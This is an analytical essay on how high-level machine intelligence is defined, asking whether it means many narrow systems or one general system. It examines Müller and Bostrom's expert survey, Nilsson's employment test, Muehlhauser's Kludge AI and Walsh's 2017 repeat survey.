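# Defining high-level machine intelligence: many narrow systems or one general system

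## The definition and what it leaves open

A high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is one that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for a questionnaire they had sent to AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They gave the definition first, then asked each expert for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that HLMI would exist. The answers depend on how each expert interpreted the definition. Two experts who agreed about every future machine could still give different years if one counted a thousand single-purpose machines as HLMI and the other required one machine that did all the work.

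Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" because they wanted a definition based on what a machine can do. They avoided "human-level intelligence" because they found it elusive and expected some respondents to resist it. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. The new term was free of those associations, but respondents who were unsure what it meant had no established usage to rely on.

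### Narrow and general systems

The definition does not specify how many machines it takes, so either many narrow systems or one general system could meet it. A narrow system does one job or task, and its makers must rebuild or retrain it before it can do another. An example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, labels AlphaGo "Virtuoso Narrow AI", using a scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. "Virtuoso" means performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

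A general system does many different kinds of work and can take on new ones without being rebuilt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5, which processes text, images and audio, as a general-purpose model. Such systems can summarise text and write computer code, among many other tasks.

The line between narrow and general is blurry. Morris and colleagues' scale has only those two categories of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this binary and proposed five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* gives protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow capability, but Bengio and colleagues count models that do it as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to predict how proteins interact or to design small peptides.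 The two classifications differ on whether adaptability is a kind of generality, and readers of the HLMI definition can differ on this too.

### Three readings

Suppose that the professions at issue include those of translator, radiologist and truck driver.

On the collective reading, HLMI exists once some machine can do the work of each of most professions, even if each profession needs a different machine. One system could translate, another could do a radiologist's work and a third could drive trucks. They could come from different companies and share no code, and the radiology system could be unable to drive. General systems may still count. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, a machine translator at human level must read and write both languages, follow the author's argument, know the subject and reproduce the author's intent. A machine that matched a professional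 translator might therefore turn out to be fairly general, whether or not its builders had aimed for that.

The common-base reading requires one trained system underneath all the professions but allows a separate adaptation for each. Developers already work this way, in two stages that Bengio and colleagues describe. In pre-training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train that model further on material from one domain, such as a large corpus of radiological images. To satisfy the common-base reading, developers would need one base model and three versions of it, one trained further on translations, one on scans and one on driving. Each version could lack the skills of the others. The definition of general-purpose AI in *Mapping General-Purpose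 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) allows for this arrangement, since it includes the use of models as pre-trained foundations for other AI systems.

On the single-system reading, one trained system must be able to do the work of most professions. The same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), would translate a contract, do a radiologist's work and drive a truck. An employer could give it instructions, a camera feed and a link to the steering, but could not retrain it between jobs. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives an example from the end of 2024, when one AI system could write a bedtime story about the user's children, another could beat anybody at Go, and no single system could do both. Together the two systems met a collective standard for stories and Go, but neither met the single-system standard.

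Other work on general AI describes the split between a common base and a single system in different terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, one of which contrasts the capability to be trained for any task with the ability to perform many predefined ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by whether the AI can learn to do tasks or can already do them. Müller and Bostrom's "can carry out" suggests present ability but does not rule out the ability to learn. It is therefore unclear whether their definition covers a machine that could teach itself radiology in a week but has not yet done so.

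The single-system reading also needs a rule for what counts as one system. ChatGPT is one product, but Bengio and colleagues note that it combines several models of different sizes and capabilities with a chat interface and other components. A company could put a thousand narrow systems behind one interface, with a program that passes each request to the right one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, would apparently accept this bundle as one system, since he allows that one agent can be a superset of many algorithms from which it chooses. He argues that a single agent with all the machine abilities of 2020 would on average outperform any person across all possible problem domains. If packaging systems together were enough to make them one system, the collective and single-system readings would differ only in whether someone had done the packaging. The two readings stay distinct only if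 we count the products of training as systems, regardless of how they are packaged.

A practical reason to count that way is that a bundle can do only the jobs someone has built a component for, so it may be unable to do a new occupation when one appears. Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019, weakens this contrast between a bundle and a general system. His collection of services includes one that develops new services, so it could take up new work even if most of its members were narrow.

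Müller and Bostrom's text suggests, though only weakly, that they meant one system. Their definition uses the singular "one that can", and they remarked that HLMI in their sense very likely implies the ability to pass a classic Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to fool a human judge. A truck-driving system and a scan-reading system could not do that, even together. But a collection that covered most professions would presumably include some machine that could converse, and the experts saw only the definition when they answered, not the remark about the Turing test.

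### The order of the readings

A system that meets the single-system reading also meets the common-base and collective readings. If one trained system can do most professions as it stands, it is a common base for them that needs no adaptation, and each of those professions has a machine that can do it. But a group of systems can meet the collective reading without any of them meeting the single-system reading. For example, three separately trained systems that could each do a different 30 per cent of professions would together cover 90 per cent, though none would come near half on its own.

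Let $T_{coll}$, $T_{base}$ and $T_{single}$ stand for the years in which the collective, common-base and single-system readings first come true. Then

$$T_{coll} \le T_{base} \le T_{single}$$

and for any year $y$ a consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

$$P(T_{coll} \le y) \ge P(T_{base} \le y) \ge P(T_{single} \le y).$$

Someone who gives the single-system reading a 50 per cent chance by 2045 must give the collective reading at least 50 per cent by then. A consistent forecaster can therefore date both readings to the same year, but cannot date the collective one later. This holds only if the rest of the definition stays fixed, including the professions, the share that counts as "most" and the standard of performance. The rule applies to each person's own forecasts. If the same consistent people dated both readings, their median date for the collective reading would also be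 no later than their median for the single-system one. If a different group dated each reading, the medians could be in the opposite order without anyone having made a mistake, because one group might be more optimistic about AI.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, give a reason to expect a wide gap, though logic alone does not determine its size. They argue that an approach that devotes finite energy to a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. On this view, specialised machines should be able to do the work of each profession before a general system can.

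This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to HLMI, because the theorem concerns performance averaged over every possible problem. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, François Chollet observes that the tasks of practical relevance in our universe are not uniformly distributed in this way. Human professions cover a small part of the space of possible problems, and many of them overlap. HLMI also requires only the performance of a typical human, so a general machine may be good enough at radiology even if a specialised one is better. And if single jobs such as translation turn out to need broad knowledge, the machines that do them will already be general, and HLMI will arrive at about the same time whether it is defined as many narrow systems or one general system.

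### Professions, occupations and tasks

Three more terms in the definition are ambiguous. "Profession" can mean work that needs long training, such as medicine or law, or any paid job, including truck driving. "Most" can mean most kinds of work or most workers, and Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify which. "Typical human" can mean a typical practitioner or a typical member of the public, who cannot read a scan. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom had to persuade this expert to answer.

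Counting professions requires a list of them. Official classifications group jobs with similar duties into occupations, and researchers usually use these as a proxy for professions. Each occupation consists of tasks. A radiologist reads scans, but also discusses findings with other doctors and performs some procedures on patients. A truck driver drives, but also secures the load and handles paperwork.

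A machine that read scans better than every living radiologist would still leave the rest of the occupation to people. The difference between doing tasks and doing occupations is larger across a whole economy. If there were a hundred occupations of ten tasks each, and machines could do nine of the ten tasks in every one, they could do 90 per cent of the tasks but not a single complete occupation. Müller and Bostrom asked about professions, so on a strict reading these machines would not count as able to carry out any of them, even though they would have changed nearly every job.

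The phrase "at least as well" is similarly unclear. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, imagines machines that give slightly worse haircuts than humans do, but at a very low price. If "well" refers only to quality, those machines would fail Müller and Bostrom's standard even if they replaced all hairdressers. AI Impacts also asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level". Müller and Bostrom's definition sets no limit on price, so such a machine could qualify as HLMI.

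### Artificial general intelligence and human-level AI

People often use "HLMI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "human-level AI" as synonyms, but Pablo and Leo, two editors of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on artificial intelligence, distinguish them. They describe human-level AI as at least as intelligent as a typical human, which can mean either that it matches people in each of the capacities that make up human intelligence or that its capacities match theirs overall. They describe AGI as having high ability across many domains and being able to generalise from one to another. They follow Müller and Bostrom in defining HLMI only by the work that gets done.

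The difference matters because HLMI and AGI could arrive separately. On the collective reading, enough narrow systems together would be HLMI even if none of them were an AGI. An AGI could also fall short of HLMI, since many definitions of AGI cover only mental work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues in which a general system handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks". That range excludes truck driving because it is physical, but Müller and Bostrom's definition includes it if it counts as a profession.

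Other writers require much more of AGI than of HLMI. Yampolskiy reserves the term AGI for an agent that can learn anything another agent can learn, and concludes that humans do not qualify. A machine could therefore do every human job and still not be an AGI by his definition.

The meaning of HLMI has also changed. For its expert surveys of 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts kept the name but redefined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers every task, where Müller and Bostrom's covers most professions, and it adds a condition on cost, so dates predicted under the two definitions are for different events.

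## Nilsson's employment test of 2005

In 2005, seven years before Müller and Bostrom began their survey, Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early leaders of AI research, made the proposal in an *AI Magazine* article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" In a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, he suggested measuring progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Unlike the pass-or-fail result of a Turing test, this fraction could rise gradually as machines became able to do more jobs.

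### The list of jobs and the measure

Nilsson took his jobs from America's Job Bank, a list of job classifications, and printed 22 of them as a sample. They include paralegal, geographer, computer programmer and marriage counsellor, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, security guard and hand packer, so he was clearly not thinking only of professions that need long training. Much of the work in the sample is physical, and software without a robot body could not do all of it. In a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) put the whole list at more than 1,500 jobs.

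His fraction counts each job title on the list once, however many people do the job. Far more people work as retail salespeople than as geographers, but being able to do either job would raise a machine's score by the same amount, about one fifteen-hundredth. "Acceptably" seems a looser standard than Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well as a typical human", since an employer might accept slightly worse work from a cheap machine.

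Nilsson was less clear about what score machines would need. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and he replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". That suggests a pass mark of 100 per cent. But in his abstract he mentions only "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes that abstract as a goal for AGI research. The abstract also refers to tasks, while the test counts jobs, so machines that could do most of the tasks in every job, but could not do any job completely, would meet the abstract's condition and score zero on the test.

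Another weakness of his reply to the sceptical colleagues is that humans do all of those jobs only as a population. Hardly anyone could work as all of a geographer, a paralegal, a roofer's helper and a marriage counsellor. The comparison with humans is a reason to expect a population of machines to cover the list, but not to expect one machine to do so.

### Capability and actual automation

Nilsson proposed to test "whether or not we have the capability to automate" the jobs, rather than whether anyone had actually automated them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013).

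The buggy whip trade collapsed when cars replaced horse-drawn carriages. If a list of jobs from 1900 included whip maker, a researcher who counted only the jobs that machines had taken over might never record it as automated, because there was little reason to build a whip-making machine once demand had gone. A researcher who counted every job that people had stopped doing would wrongly attribute the loss of the trade to automation. Nilsson could avoid both errors by asking whether a machine could make the whips.

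Capability is harder to observe than employment, however, because someone has to test whether a machine could do a job that people still do. The list of jobs also needs a date, because updating it can lower the score even if no machine has become worse at anything. Suppose machines can do 900 of 1,500 jobs, or 60 per cent. If 100 of those 900 jobs disappear and 100 new ones appear that no machine can do yet, the score on the updated list is 800 out of 1,500, or 53 per cent.

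### The case for educable systems

Nilsson argued against trying to raise the score by building a special-purpose system for each job. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. Researchers would start with a system that had minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

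He had held a similar view for at least ten years. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how AI research had moved from general problem-solving programs to "performance programs", each competent only in a limited area, and predicted a renewed effort to build general programs. These would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. In his history of AI research, Nilsson (2010) recalled that he had named such systems "habile". He also recalled proposing general-purpose robots to potential sponsors in the 1970s and 1980s. They sometimes asked exactly what the robot would do, and his answer that it was meant to be general-purpose seldom satisfied those who had a specific problem to solve.

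One argument for educable systems is that engineers building special-purpose ones would need a separate project for each of the 1,500 jobs on the list, and another whenever a new job appeared. Adams and colleagues give the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Applying its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have required engineers to reprogram a significant part of it and people to score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time they face a new kind of task.

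In his 2008 lecture, Nilsson quoted Alan Turing's point that one universal machine can do the work of many different machines, because people can program it for each job instead of engineering a separate machine. Teaching an educable system would replace much of that programming. Nilsson listed educating simple, childlike programs as one of six approaches to human-level AI, and told his audience that they would have to wait and see which succeeded.

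An educable system fits the common-base reading of HLMI most closely, because employers could teach different jobs to separate copies. It would meet the single-system reading only if one copy learned most of the jobs and could still do every job it had learned.

### Whether narrow programs could pass

The employment test does not enforce Nilsson's preference for educable systems. His measure is the fraction of jobs that "machines" can do, with no limit on how many machines may share the work. Let $N$ be the number of jobs on the list and $D(m)$ the set of those jobs that machine $m$ can do acceptably. Two different fractions are then possible:

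$$F_{coll} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_m D(m)\right|}{N}, \qquad F_{single} = \frac{\max_m |D(m)|}{N}.$$

$F_{coll}$ counts every job that at least one machine can do, and $F_{single}$ counts only the jobs that the most versatile machine can do. As worded, Nilsson's test measures $F_{coll}$. If there were 1,500 jobs and developers built a separate single-job program for each, $F_{coll}$ would be 100 per cent and $F_{single}$ would be less than 0.1 per cent.

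Nilsson wrote in his abstract that human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most paid tasks. It does not follow that machines able to do most paid tasks must amount to human-level AI, but anyone who treats a high score on the employment test as proof of human-level AI assumes that it does. That assumption is false if human-level AI has to be general and a collection of narrow programs can get the same score.

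Adams and colleagues discuss this problem for any evaluation based on a long list of tasks. They call the narrow solution a "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that chooses which piece of code to run based on an input. Developers write a specialised program for each task and add a simple harness that calls the right one. Adams and colleagues do not rule out that human intelligence works roughly like this, but they do not want to encourage the approach. They also point out that if the tasks themselves demand learning and generalisation, each specialised program must be able to learn a good deal.

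Some of the jobs in Nilsson's test would require a machine with some generality. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test and described it as a special case of Nilsson's. The Foresight Institute observes that the job of housekeeping cleaner already includes this kind of work. A developer could store data on every coffee machine ever made, but according to Adams and colleagues, kitchens vary so much that programming the robot's movements for each machine in advance would be prohibitively expensive. The only economical approach would be to build a robot that learns, and it could learn similar household chores too. It might still be useless as a paralegal, so a collection that passed the employment test could consist of machines that were each fairly general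 within one area of work.

Later summaries sometimes make the test much easier. In July 2022, Wikipedia's article on AGI described the employment test as requiring a machine to do "an economically important job" at least as well as humans. This version leaves out Nilsson's fraction, so a single narrow system, such as a good automatic proofreader, might pass it.

### Muehlhauser's Kludge AI

Muehlhauser considered four operational definitions of AGI and leaned towards the employment test, which he ranked as apparently the most demanding. The others were a 30-minute Turing test, the coffee test and a test in which a robot must earn a university degree. But he also described a machine that could score highly on the employment test without having general intelligence.

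Muehlhauser imagined researchers combining many of the best narrow algorithms into one system, a "Kludge AI". Alfred Spector, then Google's head of research, had expressed some hope for this approach, suggesting that such a combination would become intelligent if people continually gave it feedback. Muehlhauser expected the result to be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, though he acknowledged that people have uneven abilities too. He also thought the Kludge AI's abilities would probably correlate with one another, as human abilities do in IQ tests, because extra hardware would improve its performance in many domains.

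He denied the Kludge AI general intelligence for a different reason. It would not necessarily be able to solve "somewhat-arbitrary problems in somewhat-arbitrary environments" or transfer what it had learned in one domain to another.

As Muehlhauser described it, the Kludge AI would fail the employment test because it was terrible at most tasks. But developers could add better components, one job at a time, until it passed. His reason for denying it general intelligence could still apply, because even with a component for every listed job, it might not be able to solve problems outside the list. The improved Kludge AI could then pass the test he favoured without having the ability he wanted the test to detect.

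### Vocational exams, fixed lists and unannounced jobs

Muehlhauser suggested developing Nilsson's test further by drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each. The exam for truck driving could be the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's licence. He called the proposal a bit "unfair" because he doubted any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he thought many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each, and that an AGI could presumably train itself much faster.

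His defence of the proposal depends on the ability to learn, but the exams measure what a machine can already do. An AGI that had not yet studied for any of the jobs could fail every exam, while a Kludge AI with one component per exam could pass them all. The Kludge AI would then rank above the AGI, contrary to Muehlhauser's own idea of general intelligence.

Exams are also an imperfect substitute for the jobs. Davis, a computer scientist who examined the use of human tests on AI for the OECD, warns that such tests can give misleading results because they are designed to compare or assess people. A driving examiner, for instance, may not check whether a candidate can recognise a child in an unusual costume, since any human candidate can. A machine might pass the exam and still lack an ability the job requires.

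Even if the exams were perfect, developers who knew the list could build a narrow system for each exam. A short list would make this even easier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, chose two specific applications to make the goal of AGI concrete, and remarked that he could have chosen others. Developers could cover both with two separate systems.

Advance preparation can also simplify a single job. Muehlhauser's example is Google's driverless car. He says the company first mapped almost every road and parking lot in the country with high precision, which he calls a "cheat" he might not have thought of in the 1960s.

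Developers cannot prepare in the same way for a job that nobody has announced. Adams and colleagues use this idea in a proposed video-game contest that includes games the developers have not seen beforehand. They also require that programmers not reprogram a system for new tasks, though the system may change its own structure, even dramatically.

An employment test could follow the same rules. Developers would hand over a finished system before the examiners named a job. The examiners would then give the system the manuals and training period that a human recruit would get, and test it at the end. A simple collection of narrow programs would have no component for the job, and its developers could no longer add one.

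If the examiners chose a job from a published list, developers with enough money could build a program for every job on it, so keeping the choice secret would not be enough. The job would have to be one the developers could not have foreseen, perhaps because it was created after they finished the system. Even a new job might resemble an older one so closely that an existing component could do it, so the examiners would need to set several new jobs with little in common.

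A system that passed might still be a collection of systems, if one of them could build new programs, as in Drexler's model. This would not violate the ban on reprogramming, because the system would be changing itself. Unannounced jobs can therefore test whether a system can take up new work, but not whether it is one system or many.

They also give a different kind of score. Learning four out of five unfamiliar jobs would show that a machine could learn, but not what fraction of existing jobs machines could do. Nilsson's test measures that fraction, and Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" also depends on it.

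## The Müller and Bostrom survey and its repeat by Walsh

Nilsson proposed a gradual measure of how many jobs machines could do, but he did not collect forecasts. Müller and Bostrom used a single threshold, "most human professions". Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited about 550 people to say when a machine would reach it, and received 170 responses.

### The questionnaire and the answers

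Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by the work it does and gave it a new name because their respondents disagreed about the purpose of AI research, and resistance from one side could bias the results. They wanted to avoid even the terms "artificial intelligence" and "cognitive system".

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups. The first was participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second was participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012, who believed that AI research should return to general intelligence. The third was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

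Each respondent chose a year between 2012 and 5000 for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that HLMI would exist, or ticked "never". They were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median answers were:

| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
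| Greek Association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The answers behind these medians varied widely. The mean year for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because nobody could choose a year before 2012 but some respondents chose very distant ones. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of their averages. Only seven people ticked "never" for a 50 per cent chance, but 28 did so for a 90 per cent chance, and counting those 28 answers as later than any date would probably move the 90 per cent median beyond 2075. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called the medians too confident because he thought a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low.

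The AGI conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI is the same as the pooled median. They were the group most likely to picture HLMI as one general system, because they wanted to build one. A consistent forecaster cannot give an earlier date for HLMI under that reading than under the reading that allows many narrow systems, yet this group's 50 per cent median was the earliest of the four. If they did read the definition more strictly than the other groups, their greater optimism about AI outweighed the effect of the stricter reading.

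People who thought HLMI unlikely, or thought the concept confused, may have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. There was no sign in these that the missing experts expected HLMI later than those who had replied, but three responses are too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

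### Textual evidence on one system or many

Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether one machine had to do all the work. Their singular "one that can" and their remark about the Turing test suggest a single system, as does their conclusion that experts expect AI systems to reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50. Even an excellent radiology program does not have overall human ability. But "AI systems" is plural, so a reader could take the conclusion to mean that AI systems will collectively match people.

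Respondents did not see the conclusion, but they saw two other clues. A note at the top of the form explained that the survey was about progress towards the field's "original goals of intelligent machines", and in their paper Müller and Bostrom describe the original vision of AI as general human-level AI. The invitation also named Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, by which he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. An expert with these goals in mind would more naturally imagine one versatile machine than many specialised ones.

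In a later question, respondents had to suppose that HLMI existed and estimate the chance that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30. Their median answers were 10 and 75 per cent. Müller and Bostrom introduce the subject with the idea that a general system at roughly human level could create a more intelligent one, which could create another. It is less obvious how a collection of narrow systems would do this, unless one of them could do AI research. But the question refers to "machine intelligence", not "a machine intelligence", so it could also cover a collection.

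Other evidence suggests that Müller and Bostrom left open whether they meant one system or several. They deliberately based their definition on work rather than on a general "human level", which would have implied breadth in a single machine. The singular "one" also does not exclude a collection of programs packaged as a single product. Looking back on their wording, they wished they had been clearer about "most", but did not say the same about the number of machines. They may have thought it obvious that they meant one, or may not have considered the issue important.

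Bostrom's other writing points more clearly to one system. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) had used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", rather than "high-level". They defined it as a machine intelligence that could substitute for humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Common sense would be hard to assemble from separate programs for separate jobs.

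In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to the older name, "human-level machine intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, he used it there to report the experts' dates, and kept the questionnaire's definition word for word. He also used it for the survey result in an interview, Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. Earlier in the book, Bostrom discusses machines that match humans in general intelligence, which he describes as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. Readers of the book would therefore take 2040 as a date for a general machine, although the experts had been asked about professions, under a name chosen to avoid that association.

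Some later readers have also assumed that the definition refers to a single system. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paraphrases it as an "AI system" that can carry out most professions. This is a natural paraphrase, but the original does not use the words "AI system".

The 2011 poll also shows how hard it is to compare dates across definitions. Its 35 respondents gave medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for the same three probabilities. Müller and Bostrom call the two questions "quite similar", but the medians in their survey were all earlier, at 2022, 2040 and 2075. Part of the difference may be because the 2011 definition was stricter in requiring virtually all cognitive tasks, while theirs required most professions. However, the 2011 definition left out physical work.

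### How respondents read the definition

Respondents could add comments, and dozens appear in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the Thessaloniki conference website. Several show that experts noticed the ambiguity about narrow and general systems when they answered.

One anonymous respondent asked whether a system programmed for a single profession would qualify, or whether it had to be a generic system that could learn a profession from human-style education. If specialised systems counted, the respondent thought the target might already have been reached. Their answer could therefore be 2012 or some distant year, depending on how they read the definition.

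Another anonymous respondent thought that HLMI might be much easier to build than an AGI, because a machine could meet the definition by combining narrow techniques without being generally intelligent. It could use something like IBM's Watson for medical diagnosis and legal work, for example. This is close to Muehlhauser's Kludge AI, and it shows that a respondent could take the definition's "one" to mean a single machine and still count a bundle of narrow programs as HLMI.

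J. Mark Bishop took the opposite view, reading the question as asking about HLMI across most domains "simultaneously" rather than in several independent, tightly specified domains. He did not believe that combining small independent systems would produce generality, which he thought would need a further level of holistic understanding that no algorithm could supply. He therefore answered "never" to the question about dates, though he accepted that machines might match or exceed people in some constrained fields. Someone who shared his opinion of the technology but read the question more loosely might have given a year, if they thought machines could cover enough of those fields.

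C. D. Spyropoulos likewise doubted that a digital machine could combine many different human abilities, though he expected machines to take over specific tasks within professions. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, expected AGI systems to have very different experiences from humans and to end up solving different problems, so an AGI might never match people in most professions.

Most people who left a comment did not discuss the definition, so it is unclear from these comments how many of the 170 respondents held each view. The comments do show that the 2040 median combines answers to more than one question. If some respondents gave a date for a collection of narrow systems and others gave a date for a single general system, the median does not forecast when either will arrive.

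### Most professions, or most workers

Müller and Bostrom regretted using the word "most" and distinguished "most professions" from "the professions most working people do". The two can differ widely because some professions employ far more people than others.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers and ten professions, driving and retail sales employ 30 people each, and the other eight professions employ five each. Machines that can do only driving and sales cover 20 per cent of the professions but do the work of 60 per cent of the workers. They count as HLMI if each profession is weighted by the number of people it employs, but not if each profession counts once. The reverse is true of machines that can do only the other eight professions, which cover 80 per cent of the professions but do the work of 40 per cent of the workers.

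A count by title also depends on how finely professions are divided. The anonymous respondent who asked about specialised systems pointed out that "researcher" could be one profession or be split into hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher". Suppose machines can do 60 of 100 professions but cannot do research. Splitting "researcher" into 100 specialities would lengthen the list to 199 and cut the machines' share from 60 to about 30 per cent, even though their abilities had not changed. A count by workers would not change, because the same people would still be doing research.

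Even with a fixed list, "most" could mean anything above half. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the survey with an answer Nilsson gave in an interview. The interviewer had asked him when AI would be able to do around 80 per cent of jobs at least as well as humans, and Nilsson gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the three probabilities. Bostrom evidently thought 80 per cent close enough to "most" for a comparison, but a respondent who took "most" to mean 51 per cent could reasonably have given earlier years.

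Respondents were also unsure which kinds of work to include. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition presupposed android robots, because software could be an ordinary accountant or lawyer but would need a body to be a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras supposed that HLMI should cover physical as well as mental activities, and that engineering would therefore be crucial. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. Only 4.1 per cent chose robotics, while 47.9 per cent chose cognitive science, the most popular answer. Many respondents may have been thinking mainly of mental work, though 35 per cent chose "embodied systems", an approach that gives AI a body through which to sense and act.

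The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer raised the problem Nilsson had encountered with buggy whips, that the set of professions changes over time. People continually create new ones, and Pfeifer expected work as a whole to have changed by the time anything like HLMI existed. Respondents who pictured the professions of 2012 were therefore giving dates for a different set of jobs than those who pictured the professions of 2050.

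### The typical human

The expert who objected to the phrase "typical human" had identified an ambiguity that greatly changes the standard for skilled work. In surgery, a machine would have to match someone with many years of training if the phrase means a typical surgeon. If it means a typical member of the public, there is almost no standard to meet, because that person has never held a scalpel and would probably kill the patient.

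On the second interpretation, the professions that are hardest for people would become the easiest for machines. A dishwashing robot would have to be competent, because nearly everyone can wash dishes, but a robot surgeon would only have to be less dangerous than an amateur. The words "carry out" partly prevent this absurd result, since a machine that botched every operation would not be carrying out the profession of surgery, even if an amateur would do worse. The practitioner is therefore the more sensible comparison, but the definition does not mention one.

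A middle position is that the typical human is a person of average ability who has received the normal training. For surgery, this bar would be lower than the skill of a typical surgeon, because medical schools and hospitals would turn away many people of average ability. For dishwashing, the two bars would differ little, because employers are much less selective and training is short.

Even the practitioner standard can be demanding. If a typical surgeon is one of median skill, about half of working surgeons fall below the standard. Hospitals employ them anyway, so a machine could be good enough to do the job and still not meet the definition.

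The comparison also depends on which tools the human uses. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton complained in his comment to PT-AI that the questions seemed to assume "un-augmented human performance". An accountant with a spreadsheet outperforms one with a pencil, and an accountant who uses AI may outperform both. Better tools therefore raise the standard that a machine working alone must meet, if it is compared with people as they actually work. Machines compared with unaided people could meet the standard long before any employer would prefer them to a well-equipped person.

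How respondents resolved this is unknown. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions that its organisers changed the definition of HLMI partly because they feared earlier respondents had taken it to mean a relatively low level of performance.

### Walsh's repeat of 2017

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put nearly the same question to a larger, different set of people. Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suspected that participants in the AGI conferences had made Müller and Bostrom's forecasts too early. Only 29 of their 170 responses came from the most cited authors, and he expected experts who did not specialise in AGI to be more cautious.

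In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. For comparison, he invited readers of *The Conversation*, a news website that publishes work by academics, and 548 responded. Most of these readers had a degree, but few were likely to be AI researchers. They found the survey through an article about a poker program that had just beaten some of the world's best players, which may have encouraged them to predict early dates for high-level machine intelligence.

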